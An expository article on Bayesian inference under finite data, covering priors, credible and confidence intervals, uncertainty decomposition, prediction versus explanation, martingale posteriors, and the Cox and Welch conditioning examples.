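# Bayesian inference and uncertainty from finite data

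## What a posterior says about a finite set of data

Bayesian inference is a way of learning from data that uses a probability distribution to describe the remaining uncertainty about an unknown quantity, such as the survival rate of patients with a certain kind of tumour. The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* calls this explicit use of probability the essential characteristic of the method. Gelman (2008), in *Objections to Bayesian statistics*, defines Bayesian inference more precisely as "the conditional distribution of parameters and unobserved data, given observed data". A parameter, such as the survival rate, is a number that governs what the data look like but that nobody observes directly.

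Many studies have little data and no way to collect more. A trial in a rare disease, for example, may enrol every patient who qualifies and still have only a dozen. One view is that Bayesian inference matters most in this situation, where researchers want to know how much uncertainty the finite data leave. On the same view, it matters much less when the goal is only accurate prediction and the dataset is very large. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) draws this contrast between science and machine learning.

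The English clergyman Thomas Bayes, in *An Essay towards solving a problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763), asked for the chance that the unknown probability of an event lies between two stated limits, given only how often the event has happened and how often it has failed. Richard Price, who found the essay among Bayes's papers and sent it to the Royal Society, explained in a covering letter why existing results did not answer this. Abraham de Moivre had worked out how closely the frequency of an event will match its probability over a very large number of trials, but Bayes wanted to infer the probability from the data. De Moivre's rules were also exact only for an infinite number of trials, and Price pointed out that it was therefore unclear how many trials were needed to use them safely.

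### From prior to posterior

Here θ is the unknown quantity and y is the observed data. The *prior*, p(θ), is the probability distribution the analyst gives to θ before using y. The *likelihood*, p(y | θ), is the probability of y under each possible value of θ (the vertical bar means "given"). The *posterior*, p(θ | y), is the distribution of θ after conditioning on y.

Bayes' theorem connects them. The probability that θ has some value and that the data come out as y is p(θ) × p(y | θ). It is also p(y) × p(θ | y), since one may take the two in either order. Setting these equal and dividing by p(y) gives

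p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y).

The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not depend on θ and only scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, point out that "Bayes' rule" can mean either this formula, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, or the principle that conditioning on observations is the correct way to update one's beliefs. The principle is a claim about method and cannot be proved by the algebra alone.

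The simplest useful case is a series of n trials, each of which succeeds with the same unknown probability θ, independently of the others. If y of them succeed, the likelihood is proportional to

θʸ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʸ,

with one factor of θ for each success and one factor of 1 − θ for each failure. The full binomial formula has a further factor that counts the orders in which the successes could have come, but θ does not appear in it and it cancels. For the prior, take a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive settings, a and b:

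p(θ) ∝ θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". With a = b = 1 both exponents are zero and the curve is flat, so that every rate is equally probable beforehand. This is the uniform prior. Multiplying prior by likelihood means adding exponents:

p(θ | y) ∝ θᵃ⁺ʸ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ʸ⁻¹.

The posterior is again a beta distribution, with parameters a + y and b + n − y, so the update just adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, rewrite the posterior mean, (a + y)/(a + b + n), as a weighted average of the prior mean a/(a + b), with weight (a + b)/(a + b + n), and the observed frequency y/n, with weight n/(a + b + n). The prior therefore acts like a + b earlier observations. A uniform prior acts like two, one success and one failure.

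*Bayesian Inference* (Robert, Marin and Rousseau, 2010) applies this to 58 breast-cancer patients, of whom 38 survived. A uniform prior leads to a Beta(39, 21) posterior, whose mean is 39/60, or 0.65, compared with a raw frequency of 0.655. With 58 patients, the prior's two imaginary observations hardly change the estimate. The calculation is useful because the full posterior also shows how far from 0.65 the survival rate could plausibly be.

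### Nine in ten and 900 in 1,000

Suppose a procedure succeeds in nine of ten trials. Under a uniform prior, the posterior for its success rate is Beta(10, 2). A *credible interval* is a range that contains the unknown quantity with a stated posterior probability. Here the 95% interval, with 2.5% of the probability on each side, runs from about 0.59 to 0.98. If another procedure succeeds in 900 of 1,000 trials, the posterior under the same prior is Beta(901, 101), and the 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.92.

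The observed frequency is 0.9 in both the ten trials and the 1,000 trials. Success is the better guess for the next outcome in both cases, with a probability of 0.83 after the ten trials and 0.90 after the 1,000. But the uncertainty about the rate is very different. If the procedure is worth adopting only when it works at least 80% of the time, the probability that it falls short is 32% after the ten trials and practically zero after the 1,000.

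Price made the same comparison with a lottery. According to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), he wrote roughly half of the 1763 essay, including the appendix that contains all the numerical examples. In one example, a listener hears ten blanks and one prize drawn, and guesses that the true ratio of blanks to prizes lies between 9 to 1 and 11 to 1. The probability that the guess is right is only 0.077. With the observed ratio still ten to one, the probability rises to 0.25 after 100 blanks and ten prizes, and to above 0.97, for a range of nearly the same width, after 10,000 blanks and 1,000 prizes.

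### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

Most published intervals are *confidence intervals*, which don't require a prior. *Bayesian prediction intervals for assessing P-value variability in prospective replication studies* recounts that the statistician Jerzy Neyman began from the posterior, saw that calculating it requires a prior, and developed confidence intervals to avoid needing one. In Neyman's construction, the true value is fixed and the ends of the interval vary with the data. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* formally defines a 95% confidence interval as a random interval that has a 95% probability of containing the parameter, where the probability refers to the data that might arise for a fixed value of that parameter. The share of repeated datasets in which an interval contains the true value is its *coverage*.

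Coverage is a property of the procedure. Before the data arrive, a 95% procedure has a 95% chance of producing an interval that contains the true value. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* argues that once the procedure has produced an actual interval, say 0.1 to 0.9, the theory assigns that interval only a probability of 0 or 1, because it either contains the fixed value or does not. Readers still tend to take 95% as the probability that this particular interval contains the true value. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found such misreadings in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience. These readers wanted to know where the true value probably lies, given their data. A credible interval gives a range that probably contains it, but calculating one requires a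 prior.

The coverage of a credible interval is the proportion of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value. If the true rate is 0.9 and each ten-trial experiment is analysed with a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval contains 0.9 after eight, nine or ten successes. After seven successes the interval ends at 0.89, and after fewer it ends lower still. Eight or more successes occur in 93% of repetitions, so the coverage at this rate is 93%, slightly below the stated 95%.

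*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The same intervals are calibrated on average over the prior. If the true rate varied from one experiment to the next, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, exactly 95% of the intervals would contain it in the long run. This mathematical guarantee does not cover any particular rate, and it does not hold if the rates of real procedures cluster where the prior put little probability.

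### Uncertainty about the rate and randomness in the outcome

The *posterior predictive distribution* is a forecast for new data, made by averaging a model's forecasts over the posterior. For the next trial alone, it reduces to the posterior mean, which gave the earlier figures of 0.83 and 0.90. For several future trials, Lancaster University's lecture notes *Week 3* derive the beta-binomial distribution, which is more spread out than a binomial distribution because the rate is uncertain too. After nine successes in ten trials, it gives a 5.5% probability that five or fewer of the next ten trials succeed. After 900 successes in 1,000, that probability is about 0.2%. A *plug-in prediction*, which treats the best single estimate (here 0.9) as the true value, gives 0.16% in both cases. Uncertainty about the rate can therefore matter for prediction as well, though it hardly shows in the forecast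 of a single outcome.

The reason it hardly shows is that most of the uncertainty about a single outcome has another source. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge about the model or its parameters, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcomes themselves. A result called the law of total variance splits the variance of a forecast into these two parts. For a single trial it reads

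variance of the next outcome = posterior average of θ(1 − θ) + posterior variance of θ.

The first term is the randomness that would remain if one knew θ exactly. The second comes from not knowing θ. After nine successes in ten trials, the terms are about 0.128 and 0.011, so not knowing θ accounts for about 8% of the total. After 900 successes in 1,000 trials, it accounts for 0.1%. The first term falls only to about 0.091, and it does so because the estimate of θ rises from 0.83 to 0.90. Further data with the same share of successes would leave this term near 0.09.

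The same is true of measurements. Sosa and colleagues take readings that scatter around an unknown mean with a variance of 1. The variance of the forecast for the next reading is 1 plus the posterior variance of the mean. As readings accumulate, the posterior variance tends to zero, but the forecast variance never falls below 1.

Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a physicist who counts random events and estimates their average rate. As the count grows, the error bar on the rate narrows, which means there is less uncertainty about that parameter. Some people confuse this with a reduction in statistical noise, but the individual events are as random as before.

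The line between the two also depends partly on the model. A die roll counts as random in a model that ignores how the die left the hand, but a model that tracked the throw in enough detail could predict it. Haußmann and colleagues make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where standard theory holds that no added detail would help.

### What the posterior is conditional on

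Each probability in the example depends on the data, on the prior and on the model. Change any of them and the answer changes.

More data reduce uncertainty about a quantity only if they bear on it. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) gives the example of a hidden fair coin that has landed heads or tails. At one site, every observation is a fresh coin toss unrelated to the hidden coin. At a second site, every observation matches the hidden coin. An analyst who samples only the first site will still give heads a probability of one half after a million observations, but a single observation from the second site would reveal how the coin landed. The analyst's uncertainty is epistemic, since someone who knew how the coin had landed would have none. Young uses the example to criticize a common definition in machine learning, that epistemic uncertainty is whatever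 uncertainty more data would remove. The example seems to show that the definition must specify which data.

Doubts about the prior began with Bayes himself. He first assumed that an unknown probability is as likely to lie in any one range as in any other of equal width, which is the uniform prior. Price reports that Bayes came to think that not everyone would find this postulate reasonable, and moved the argument for it into a separate note. One difficulty is that a uniform prior is flat only on the chosen scale. Robert and colleagues show that a uniform prior on a rate θ becomes a humped curve when the rate is expressed as its log odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)). A flat prior on the log-odds scale would therefore express different assumptions about the rate.

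This matters more in some cases than in others. The Jeffreys prior, another common default for success rates, is Beta(½, ½). After nine successes in ten, it gives a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.99, compared with 0.59 to 0.98 under the uniform prior. Few decisions would change because of that difference. A sceptic who had reason to expect a rate near one half, and gave that expectation the weight of 20 earlier observations, would start from Beta(10, 10) and end with a mean of 0.63. After 900 successes in 1,000, the same sceptic's mean would be 0.89, because the data would outweigh the prior. Gelman, writing as an imaginary opponent of Bayesian methods, complains that subjective priors do not "transfer well from person to person". The complaint has some force with ten observations, and anyone who reports such a posterior should also report the prior.

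Readers most easily forget that a posterior is conditional on the model, because the model enters through the likelihood and looks like part of the data. Robert and colleagues state that a Bayesian analysis does not assert that its model is true. Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, also hold that Bayesian inference is coherent only conditional on the probability model the analyst has assumed. Under the example's model, all trials share one success rate and no trial affects another. Suppose instead that the 1,000 trials came in ten batches of 100, and that all the trials in a batch succeeded or failed together because they used the same supply of an ingredient. Nine good batches would produce 900 successes. The formula would still return an interval of 0.88 to 0.92, but the data would contain only ten independent outcomes, which support an interval of 0.59 to 0.98.

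## Inference and prediction as different aims

When a procedure has succeeded in nine of ten trials, inference means estimating how often it works and how uncertain that estimate is, while prediction means forecasting whether the next trial will succeed. Statisticians have argued since at least the 1970s about which of these is the purpose of statistics, and those who distinguish them do not all define the distinction in the same way.

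### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a box that takes in variables, such as a patient's test results, and produces a response, such as survival or death. A statistician may want to predict the response to new inputs, or to learn how the inputs are related to it. Breiman divided statisticians by how they approach both goals. The "data modeling culture" assumes a probability model for the inside of the box, estimates its parameters and draws conclusions from them. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in this group, including Bayesians. The "algorithmic modeling culture" treats the inside of the box as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts well.

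Breiman judged a model by its accuracy on a test set, meaning cases held out when the model is fitted. As a consultant in the 1970s, he tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. He fitted his equations to five years of data and tested them on the next two. They raised too many false alarms, and he called the project a failure. He trusted such tests more than the usual checks of model fit, which rarely reject a bad model when there are many variables. Conclusions drawn from a model's parameters are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", so the parameters may mislead if the model is a poor match for nature.

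One of his examples uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements on each. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability, was wrong 17.4% of the time. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees built on random resamples of the data, was wrong 12.3% of the time. Logistic regression identified measurements 7 and 11 as important, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting that everyone survives. The random forest instead identified measurements 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone was wrong 14.3% of the time.

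Breiman concluded that better predictors also give more reliable information about the mechanism. He therefore treated prediction as a test of inference as well as a goal. The hepatitis data are weak support for such a general claim, because the gap between the two methods is only about eight patients in 155 and the error rates are estimates from a finite sample.

Breiman also observed that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 candidate variables for a regression equation, and that many of the resulting equations may predict almost equally well while differing in which variables appear important. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses to one incident give different accounts of it. A posterior calculated within one of these equations would describe the uncertainty about its coefficients, but it would not show that an equation with other variables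 predicts about as well unless the analyst had included that equation in the model from the start.

In one of the replies the journal printed, the British statistician David Cox said he preferred to start from a scientific question and turn to the data afterwards. He accepted that a purely empirical method may be best when the new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term flood forecasting. But many forecasts concern changed conditions. Cox gave the example of predicting how a 10% cut in the medical use of X-rays would affect cancer rates in the United States. Existing records cannot provide a test set for that forecast, because nobody has yet made the cut. Cox wanted a model to connect with background knowledge, to have parameters with a meaning in the subject, and to give a sensible assessment of precision. He also wanted an adequate fit, but not as the main basis for choosing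 a model. He warned that both confidence intervals and Bayesian posterior intervals hold under idealized conditions and are "often lower bounds to real uncertainty".

Bradley Efron, an American statistician, replied that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office is content with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but the doctor who collected the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease. Efron also wrote that estimation and testing are a form of prediction, which blurs his distinction between prediction and understanding. In his example, drug A did better than drug B in 20 patients, and one wants to know whether it would still do better in all possible patients.

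In his response, Breiman conceded that when there are too few data to support predictions and a policy decision cannot wait, it was reasonable to build a model from the available data, scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. His case against models was about large, complicated datasets. *The Two Cultures*, a comment written 20 years later, still objects that he made prediction primary and explanation secondary, and so mistook one component of science for the whole.

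### Explaining, estimating and predicting

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses a statistical model to test a causal theory, from predictive modelling, which applies any model or algorithm to forecast new observations. Explanatory modelling succeeds when the model matches the theory closely enough to test it, and predictive modelling succeeds when the forecasts are accurate. Shmueli's example of explanation is a 2003 study of online shopping. The researchers hypothesized that people intend to use a website because they find it useful and easy to use, and that ease of use also makes it seem more useful. They could not measure usefulness in this sense directly, because it is an abstract construct, so they had to find measurable stand-ins for it before fitting a model.

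The mathematical part of the argument splits the expected squared error of a forecast into three terms:

expected squared error = variance of the new outcome + bias² + variance of the estimate.

Bias is the error that comes from using the wrong model, while the variance of the estimate comes from having only a sample. Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, because a biased model misrepresents the theory. A forecaster cares only about total error, and may accept some bias to reduce the variance.

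Suppose readings scatter with a variance of 1 around a true mean of 0.2, and an analyst has ten of them. Forecasting the next reading by the sample mean gives an expected squared error of 1.10, with 1 from the scatter of the next reading and 0.1 from error in estimating the mean. Forecasting it as zero, from a model that wrongly rules out any effect, gives 1.04, with 1 from the scatter and 0.04 from the squared bias. The wrong model predicts better, but it is useless for finding out whether there is an effect because it assumes there is none. With 1,000 readings, the sample mean's expected squared error falls to 1.001, so the model that allows for an effect also predicts better.

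This distinction differs slightly from the one between a posterior and a forecast. Estimating the survival rate of patients with a certain tumour, and the uncertainty of that estimate, involves no causal theory and isn't a forecast for a particular patient. Shmueli also mentions descriptive modelling, which summarizes the structure of data, but leaves it aside.

In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) treated estimation as a separate aim, between prediction and attribution, his term for deciding which variables matter. The aim of estimation is to get close to a true curve or surface that is observed only with noise. For example, Efron used data on 164 male doctors who took varying shares of the intended dose of a cholesterol-lowering drug. He fitted a smooth curve of cholesterol reduction against the share taken, with error bars showing how far it might lie from the true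 curve. Purely predictive algorithms have no true curve to estimate, and Efron judged them by their error rate on new cases.

Efron's simplest example shows why the choice of aim matters. It compares the average and the median of 25 readings from a normal distribution as estimates of the distribution's unknown mean. The median's expected squared error is 1.57 times that of the average when estimating the true mean, but only 1.02 times when forecasting one new reading. Most of the forecast error comes from the new reading's own randomness, so using a worse estimator adds little to it. In a footnote, Efron considers forecasting the average of several new readings. The ratio is 1.16 for ten new readings and 1.46 for 100, and it approaches 1.57 as their number grows. He writes that one can think of estimation as the prediction of future means.

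Prediction differs even more from attribution, the task of identifying which variables matter. In a study of 102 men, 52 of them with prostate cancer, Efron trained a random forest on the activity of 6,033 genes in half of the men and tested it on the other 51. It misclassified one of them. He then removed the 348 genes that the forest had used and trained a new forest on the rest, which made no errors. He removed the 364 genes that this one had used, and the next forest made one error. Many genes evidently carry a little information about the disease, and different combinations of them predict it almost perfectly, so we can learn little about which genes matter from the success of any one forest.

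The 2% error rate also depended on splitting the men at random. When Efron instead trained the forest on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested it on those with the highest, it misclassified 12 of 51, or 24%. He suspected that the study's methods had changed slightly as it went on. A random split hides such changes because it makes the test cases resemble the training cases. Efron wrote that he would hesitate to recommend the rule to a friend worried about prostate cancer. The result illustrates Cox's point about changed conditions. It is evidence against treating test-set accuracy as a general measure of what one has learned, but it doesn't favour Bayesian methods in particular, because a posterior calculated from the early patients could have misled in the same way.

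### The distinction in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have mostly adopted Breiman's criterion. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) complain that research on neural networks concentrates on accuracy in tasks with large image and language datasets, and neglects uncertainty, scientific data and tasks in which a system keeps learning or chooses what to observe next. They advocate Bayesian deep learning, which puts a probability distribution on a neural network's parameters instead of settling on one set of values, as ordinary training does. In chemistry and materials science, for instance, experiments are expensive, and researchers can use estimates of their uncertainty to choose the next one. One co-author, Laurence Aitchison, argued in the same year that prediction from abundant data does not need Bayes.

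Their opening example is about confidence. In January 2024 they gave two chat assistants the chemical notation for sulphuric acid and asked whether it stood for osmium tetroxide. Both said it did, one with a stated confidence of 100% and the other with 90%. A test of accuracy would count two wrong answers but miss the further fault that users had no warning of the error.

This contrast is between accuracy and uncertainty, and much of that uncertainty is about predictions. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that the individual parameters of a neural network may seem less worth interpreting, since the network only approximates some unknown process. Its posterior is then mainly a way to attach well-calibrated probabilities to forecasts. In a clinical study, however, the posterior for a survival rate may itself be the result the doctors wanted. An argument for Bayesian methods in one setting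 does not automatically apply to the other.

*Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, records a November 2024 debate at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, on the motion "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs" (large language models). Supporters held that Bayesian methods must work at that scale to stay relevant. Opponents answered that the methods have a crucial role in small-data problems and scientific experiments, whatever happens with language models. Participants also conceded that other methods can sometimes quantify uncertainty. One is the bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much an estimate varies.

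In a talk at the seminar, Alexander Alemi argued that prediction and explanation used to go together in science and that machine learning has separated them. Bayesian methods once seemed to offer both. Alemi noted that their guarantee of optimal prediction holds only on average and only if the model is correctly specified. If competing theories may each contain a powerful prediction machine, scientists need something other than prediction to choose between them. The seminar's report shows that specialists now take the distinction seriously and that some of them use it to defend Bayesian methods. However, these are arguments from a debate and still need to be tested against results.

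### The view that inference is prediction

Some Bayesians reject the distinction. Seymour Geisser wrote in 1975, in a passage Shmueli quotes, that predicting observable quantities is "of much greater relevance than the estimate of what are often artificial constructs", meaning parameters. On this view, people observe only successes and failures, and a success rate is a device for predicting future outcomes from past ones.

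The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had given the view a mathematical basis in the 1930s. He considered parameters "metaphysical" and held that probability statements should concern only what one can observe. Suppose an analyst judges that the order of the trials is irrelevant, so that any two sequences of the same length with the same number of successes are equally probable, however long the sequences are. This property is called exchangeability. De Finetti proved that such an analyst's probabilities must be the same as if there were an unknown rate θ with some prior, and the trials were independent given θ. The analyst doesn't need to believe that θ exists, because the parameter and its prior both follow from a judgement about observable events.

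Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turn the idea into a procedure. An analyst who had seen the entire population would know the quantity of interest exactly. Uncertainty about it exists because the rest of the population is unseen, so the analyst can simulate the unseen part:

1. Start from the real data and work out a probability forecast for the next observation.
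2. Draw an observation at random from that forecast and add it to the data.
3. Update the forecast and draw again, until the quantity of interest has settled down.
4. Record its value, go back to the real data and repeat the whole simulation many times.

The recorded values form a distribution for the quantity. The real data stay fixed, whereas the coverage of a confidence interval concerns other datasets that might have arisen.

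In the ten-trial example with a uniform prior, the forecast probability of success is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. After nine successes in ten, that is 10/12. If the simulated eleventh trial succeeds, the probability for the twelfth is 11/13, and if it fails, 10/13. As more trials are simulated, the success rate settles, perhaps near 0.9 in one run and near 0.7 in another. Over many runs, these limiting rates follow the Beta(10, 2) distribution, which is the ordinary posterior. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that the distribution of limiting rates matches the posterior quite generally.

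Fong and colleagues generated ten readings with a true mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and combined them with a prior centred on zero. The posterior mean was 1.84, with a standard deviation of 0.30. They then simulated 1,000 further readings, recalculating the posterior mean after each one, and repeated this many times. The posterior mean settled at a different value in each run, and the distribution of these final values closely matched the original posterior.

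The procedure is named after the martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. In the ten-trial example, the forecast will move from 0.833 to either 0.846, with probability 10/12, or 0.769, with probability 2/12, so its expected value is still 0.833. Simulated data therefore cannot shift the estimate systematically. They only show how far it might still move if more real data arrived.

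Fong and colleagues then drop the prior and the likelihood. Their method works with any forecasting rule that meets conditions like this one, which make the simulation settle. The quantity of interest can be a median or another statistic that isn't a parameter of any model. They call the resulting distribution a martingale posterior. Statisticians have since extended the method to time series and other problems, and *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) applies it to sorting data into groups.

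*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) describes martingale posteriors as "prior-free", but only in the sense that nobody states a prior for the parameters. The assumptions are in the forecasting rule instead, and with few data they matter as much as a prior does. For example, a rule that uses the observed frequency as the probability of the next success is also a martingale. After nine successes in ten, it gives a 95% interval from 0.66 to above 0.99, compared with 0.59 to 0.98 under the uniform prior. After ten successes in ten, it forecasts success with certainty, so every simulated future is identical and the posterior shows no uncertainty about the rate after only ten trials. The uniform prior would still allow rates down to about 0.72.

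### What is left of the distinction

If the predictive view is right, a parameter is a summary of future observations, and estimating it is a kind of forecasting. Efron's footnote about future means implies the same. But a forecast of one outcome still behaves very differently from a forecast of a long-run average.

The success rate makes this exact. Suppose the task is to forecast the share of successes in the next m trials, after n trials and with a uniform prior. By the law of total variance, not knowing the rate then accounts for a fraction

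m / (m + n + 2)

of the total variance. When m is 1, this gives the earlier figures of 8% after ten trials and 0.1% after 1,000. When m is 100, the fraction is 89% after ten trials and 9% after 1,000. As m grows without limit the fraction approaches one, and the forecast becomes the posterior for the rate.

The difference between prediction and inference is partly one of degree, and depends on how many future cases the answer covers compared with the number already observed. A forecaster with 1,000 observations can ignore uncertainty about the rate with almost no harm when scoring each new case separately. But a health service that uses the same data to forecast total successes among 100,000 patients needs to account for that uncertainty. If it treats the observed rate of 0.9 as exact, it will expect the number of successes to have a standard deviation of about 95, whereas allowing for uncertainty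 about the rate gives about 950. Bayesian inference therefore matters less for prediction from large datasets when predictions are scored one at a time, but an aggregate forecast can need the posterior even when the dataset is fairly large.

The predictive view does not remove the distinction that Shmueli and Cox drew. Fong and colleagues' procedure simulates patients from the same population and under the same conditions as the real ones, so simulating more of them cannot show what would happen if doctors changed the treatment or ordered fewer X-rays. The procedure also assumes that the complete data would determine the answer, but some data never would. For example, even an endless series of unrelated tosses would not resolve the uncertainty about Young's hidden coin. In such cases an analyst needs assumptions about causes or about how the measurements arise, which a rule for forecasting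 more of the same data does not provide.

### What researchers say they use Bayes for

Statisticians' arguments about aims may not match what researchers do. In *A Systematic Review of Bayesian Articles in Psychology* (2017), van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues examined 1,579 articles published between 1990 and 2015. Many of these did not use Bayesian methods to analyse data. In 456, for example, Bayes' theorem was a theory of how people perceive or reason. The reviewers counted reasons for choosing Bayesian methods only in 167 articles that applied regression-type models to data on people.

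| Reason given | Share of the 167 articles |
|---|---|
| Other methods could not estimate the model, or had trouble doing so | 27.5% |
| Bayes factors, which measure how far data shift the odds between two hypotheses | 15.6% |
| Small samples | 14.4% |
| Use of prior knowledge | 12.6% |
| Results with a more intuitive interpretation | 12.6% |
| Flexible modelling | 10.8% |
| Advantages of credible intervals over confidence intervals | 7.8% |
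| Dealing with uncertainty | 6.6% |
| No clear argument | 11.4% |

The most common reason was that the software for other methods failed or the calculation was too hard. Only 11 articles explicitly named uncertainty. That number probably understates interest in uncertainty, since small samples, credible intervals and intuitive interpretation are all connected with it. An article could give several reasons, so the share that mentioned at least one of these four is between 14% and 41%. The review covers published justifications, which may differ from real motives, and it stops in 2015. Still, it gives little support to the idea that psychologists adopted Bayesian methods mainly to express uncertainty from finite data.

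Van de Schoot and colleagues found that 31% of the 167 articles did not discuss the prior, and another 24% described it too vaguely to reproduce. When the sample was small, readers of those articles could not tell how much of the posterior came from the data.

Prediction was also rare in information-systems research. Shmueli reports a search of 1,072 papers published in two of the field's leading journals between 1990 and 2006. Only 52 were empirical papers that claimed to predict anything, and only seven of those built or tested a predictive model properly. The other 45 made predictive claims without the kind of test Breiman would have required.

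In *bayesics*, a paper about their statistical software, Sewell and Arakkal (2026) counted phrases in biomedical articles catalogued by Europe PMC from 1981 to 2025. The share that mention a "credible interval" has risen steeply since about 2003, but "confidence interval" remains far more common. They conjecture that teachers teach the older methods because journals and regulators expect them, and that journals and regulators expect them because the people who work there learned those methods.

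Counting phrases shows which intervals authors report, but not how readers interpret them. Sewell and Arakkal write that credible intervals are "precisely what practitioners wish confidence intervals were", and note that people often misread one as the other. This misreading is only indirect evidence of such a wish, since some readers may have learned the wrong definition.

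## The case for conditioning on the data in hand

Coverage is arguably the wrong thing to report once the data are in, because it is an average over datasets that might have occurred but did not. Better teaching could correct misreadings of confidence intervals that come from learning the wrong definition, but it would not answer this objection. David Cox, who was not a Bayesian, made one of the clearest arguments for the objection.

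### Cox's two instruments

In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, Cox (1958) imagined tossing a coin to decide which of two populations to sample. Both have the same unknown mean θ, but one is far more spread out, and the researcher knows which one the coin picked. Statisticians usually retell this as a choice between a crude and a precise measuring instrument. The blog post *Cox's (1958) weighing machine example* (2017) gives a simple version with two scales, one always right and the other right half the time. Choosing between them by coin toss gives a correct reading three-quarters of the time, but it would be strange to quote that figure for a reading known to come from the less reliable scale.

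Cox showed that following standard theory can lead to something just as strange. Suppose the researcher tests whether θ is zero and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The natural rule is to reject zero if the reading is more than 1.64 standard deviations above it, using the standard deviation of the instrument that took the reading. Another rule has more power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real effect. Its cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations for the crude instrument and 5 for the precise one. The false-alarm rate is then about 10% with the crude instrument and almost zero with the precise one, which averages to 5%. If θ equals one standard deviation of the crude instrument, the chance of detecting it with that instrument rises from 26% to 39%, while the precise one detects it almost every time under either rule.

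A researcher with a crude reading 1.4 standard deviations above zero would therefore report a significant result because the coin might have picked a better instrument. Cox thought this acceptable if the aim is a rule with stated long-run properties, but he wrote that the unconditional test is "surely no good" for learning from the data one has. He proposed comparing the data only with possible data that match them in every feature that has no bearing on θ, such as which instrument took the reading. Cox called such a feature an *ancillary statistic*, a term he took from Ronald Fisher. Its distribution does not depend on θ, but it may show how precise the data are.

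None of this required a prior. Cox excluded prior information from statistical inference unless a random process with known probabilities had produced θ.

### Welch's example

The British statistician B. L. Welch had already published a sharper example in 1939. Two draws come from a uniform distribution of width 1, centred on an unknown value θ. Each draw is equally likely to fall above or below θ, so the two fall on opposite sides half the time. The interval between them is therefore a valid 50% confidence interval.

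Now let d be the distance between the draws. If d is more than 0.5, the interval must contain θ, because two draws on the same side of θ can't be more than 0.5 apart. For smaller distances, consider the midpoint of the two draws. At a given d, the pair can slide along the distribution until one draw reaches an end, so the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length 1 − d around θ. The interval contains θ only when the midpoint is within d/2 of it, which is a stretch of length d. The chance is therefore

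d / (1 − d).

When the draws are 0.01 apart, the interval between them contains θ about 1% of the time. Three-quarters of all pairs are less than 0.5 apart, and their intervals contain θ a third of the time on average. The intervals for the other quarter always contain it. The overall rate is therefore exactly 50%, but that figure is badly wrong for draws that are 0.01 or 0.9 apart.

A Bayesian with a flat prior gets the right figure each time. The likelihood is the same for every θ within 0.5 of both draws and zero elsewhere, so the posterior is flat over a range of length 1 − d, where d is the distance between the draws. If the draws are 3.20 and 3.21, θ may be anywhere from 2.71 to 3.70, and the probability that it lies between the draws is about 1%. If they are 3.0 and 3.9, θ must be between 3.4 and 3.5, so the probability is 100%. The middle half of the posterior is a 50% credible interval,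 which runs from 2.96 to 3.45 in the first case and from 3.425 to 3.475 in the second. For every d, this interval contains θ in exactly half of repeated datasets with that distance between the draws.

Welch drew the opposite conclusion. Neyman's theory ranks procedures with equal coverage by how often they include false values, and by that standard the Bayesian interval is not the best. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* illustrates the top-ranked procedure with an example in which rescuers are looking for the hatch at the centre of a lost 10-metre submersible. The submersible releases two bubbles at random points along its length, and the procedure takes the interval between them and trims off any impossible positions. Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres produce the interval 1 to 1.5, although the hatch could be anywhere in a range of 9.5 metres. Bubbles at −3.5 and 6 metres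 produce the same interval, but in that case the hatch must be inside it.

Almudevar (2026), in *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem*, replies that having many valid intervals is an advantage because different purposes call for different ones. Suppose the rescuers will search an entire interval and want to succeed in half of all rescues while searching as little as possible on average. On Welch's scale, their best plan is to search every possible position when the draws are at least 0.29 apart, and otherwise to search nowhere. They would search an average length of 0.24, compared with 0.33 for the Bayesian interval. This could be a sensible policy for a rescue service with many calls, but each rescue attempt is either certain to succeed or certain to fail, so 50% is not the chance of success in any single attempt.

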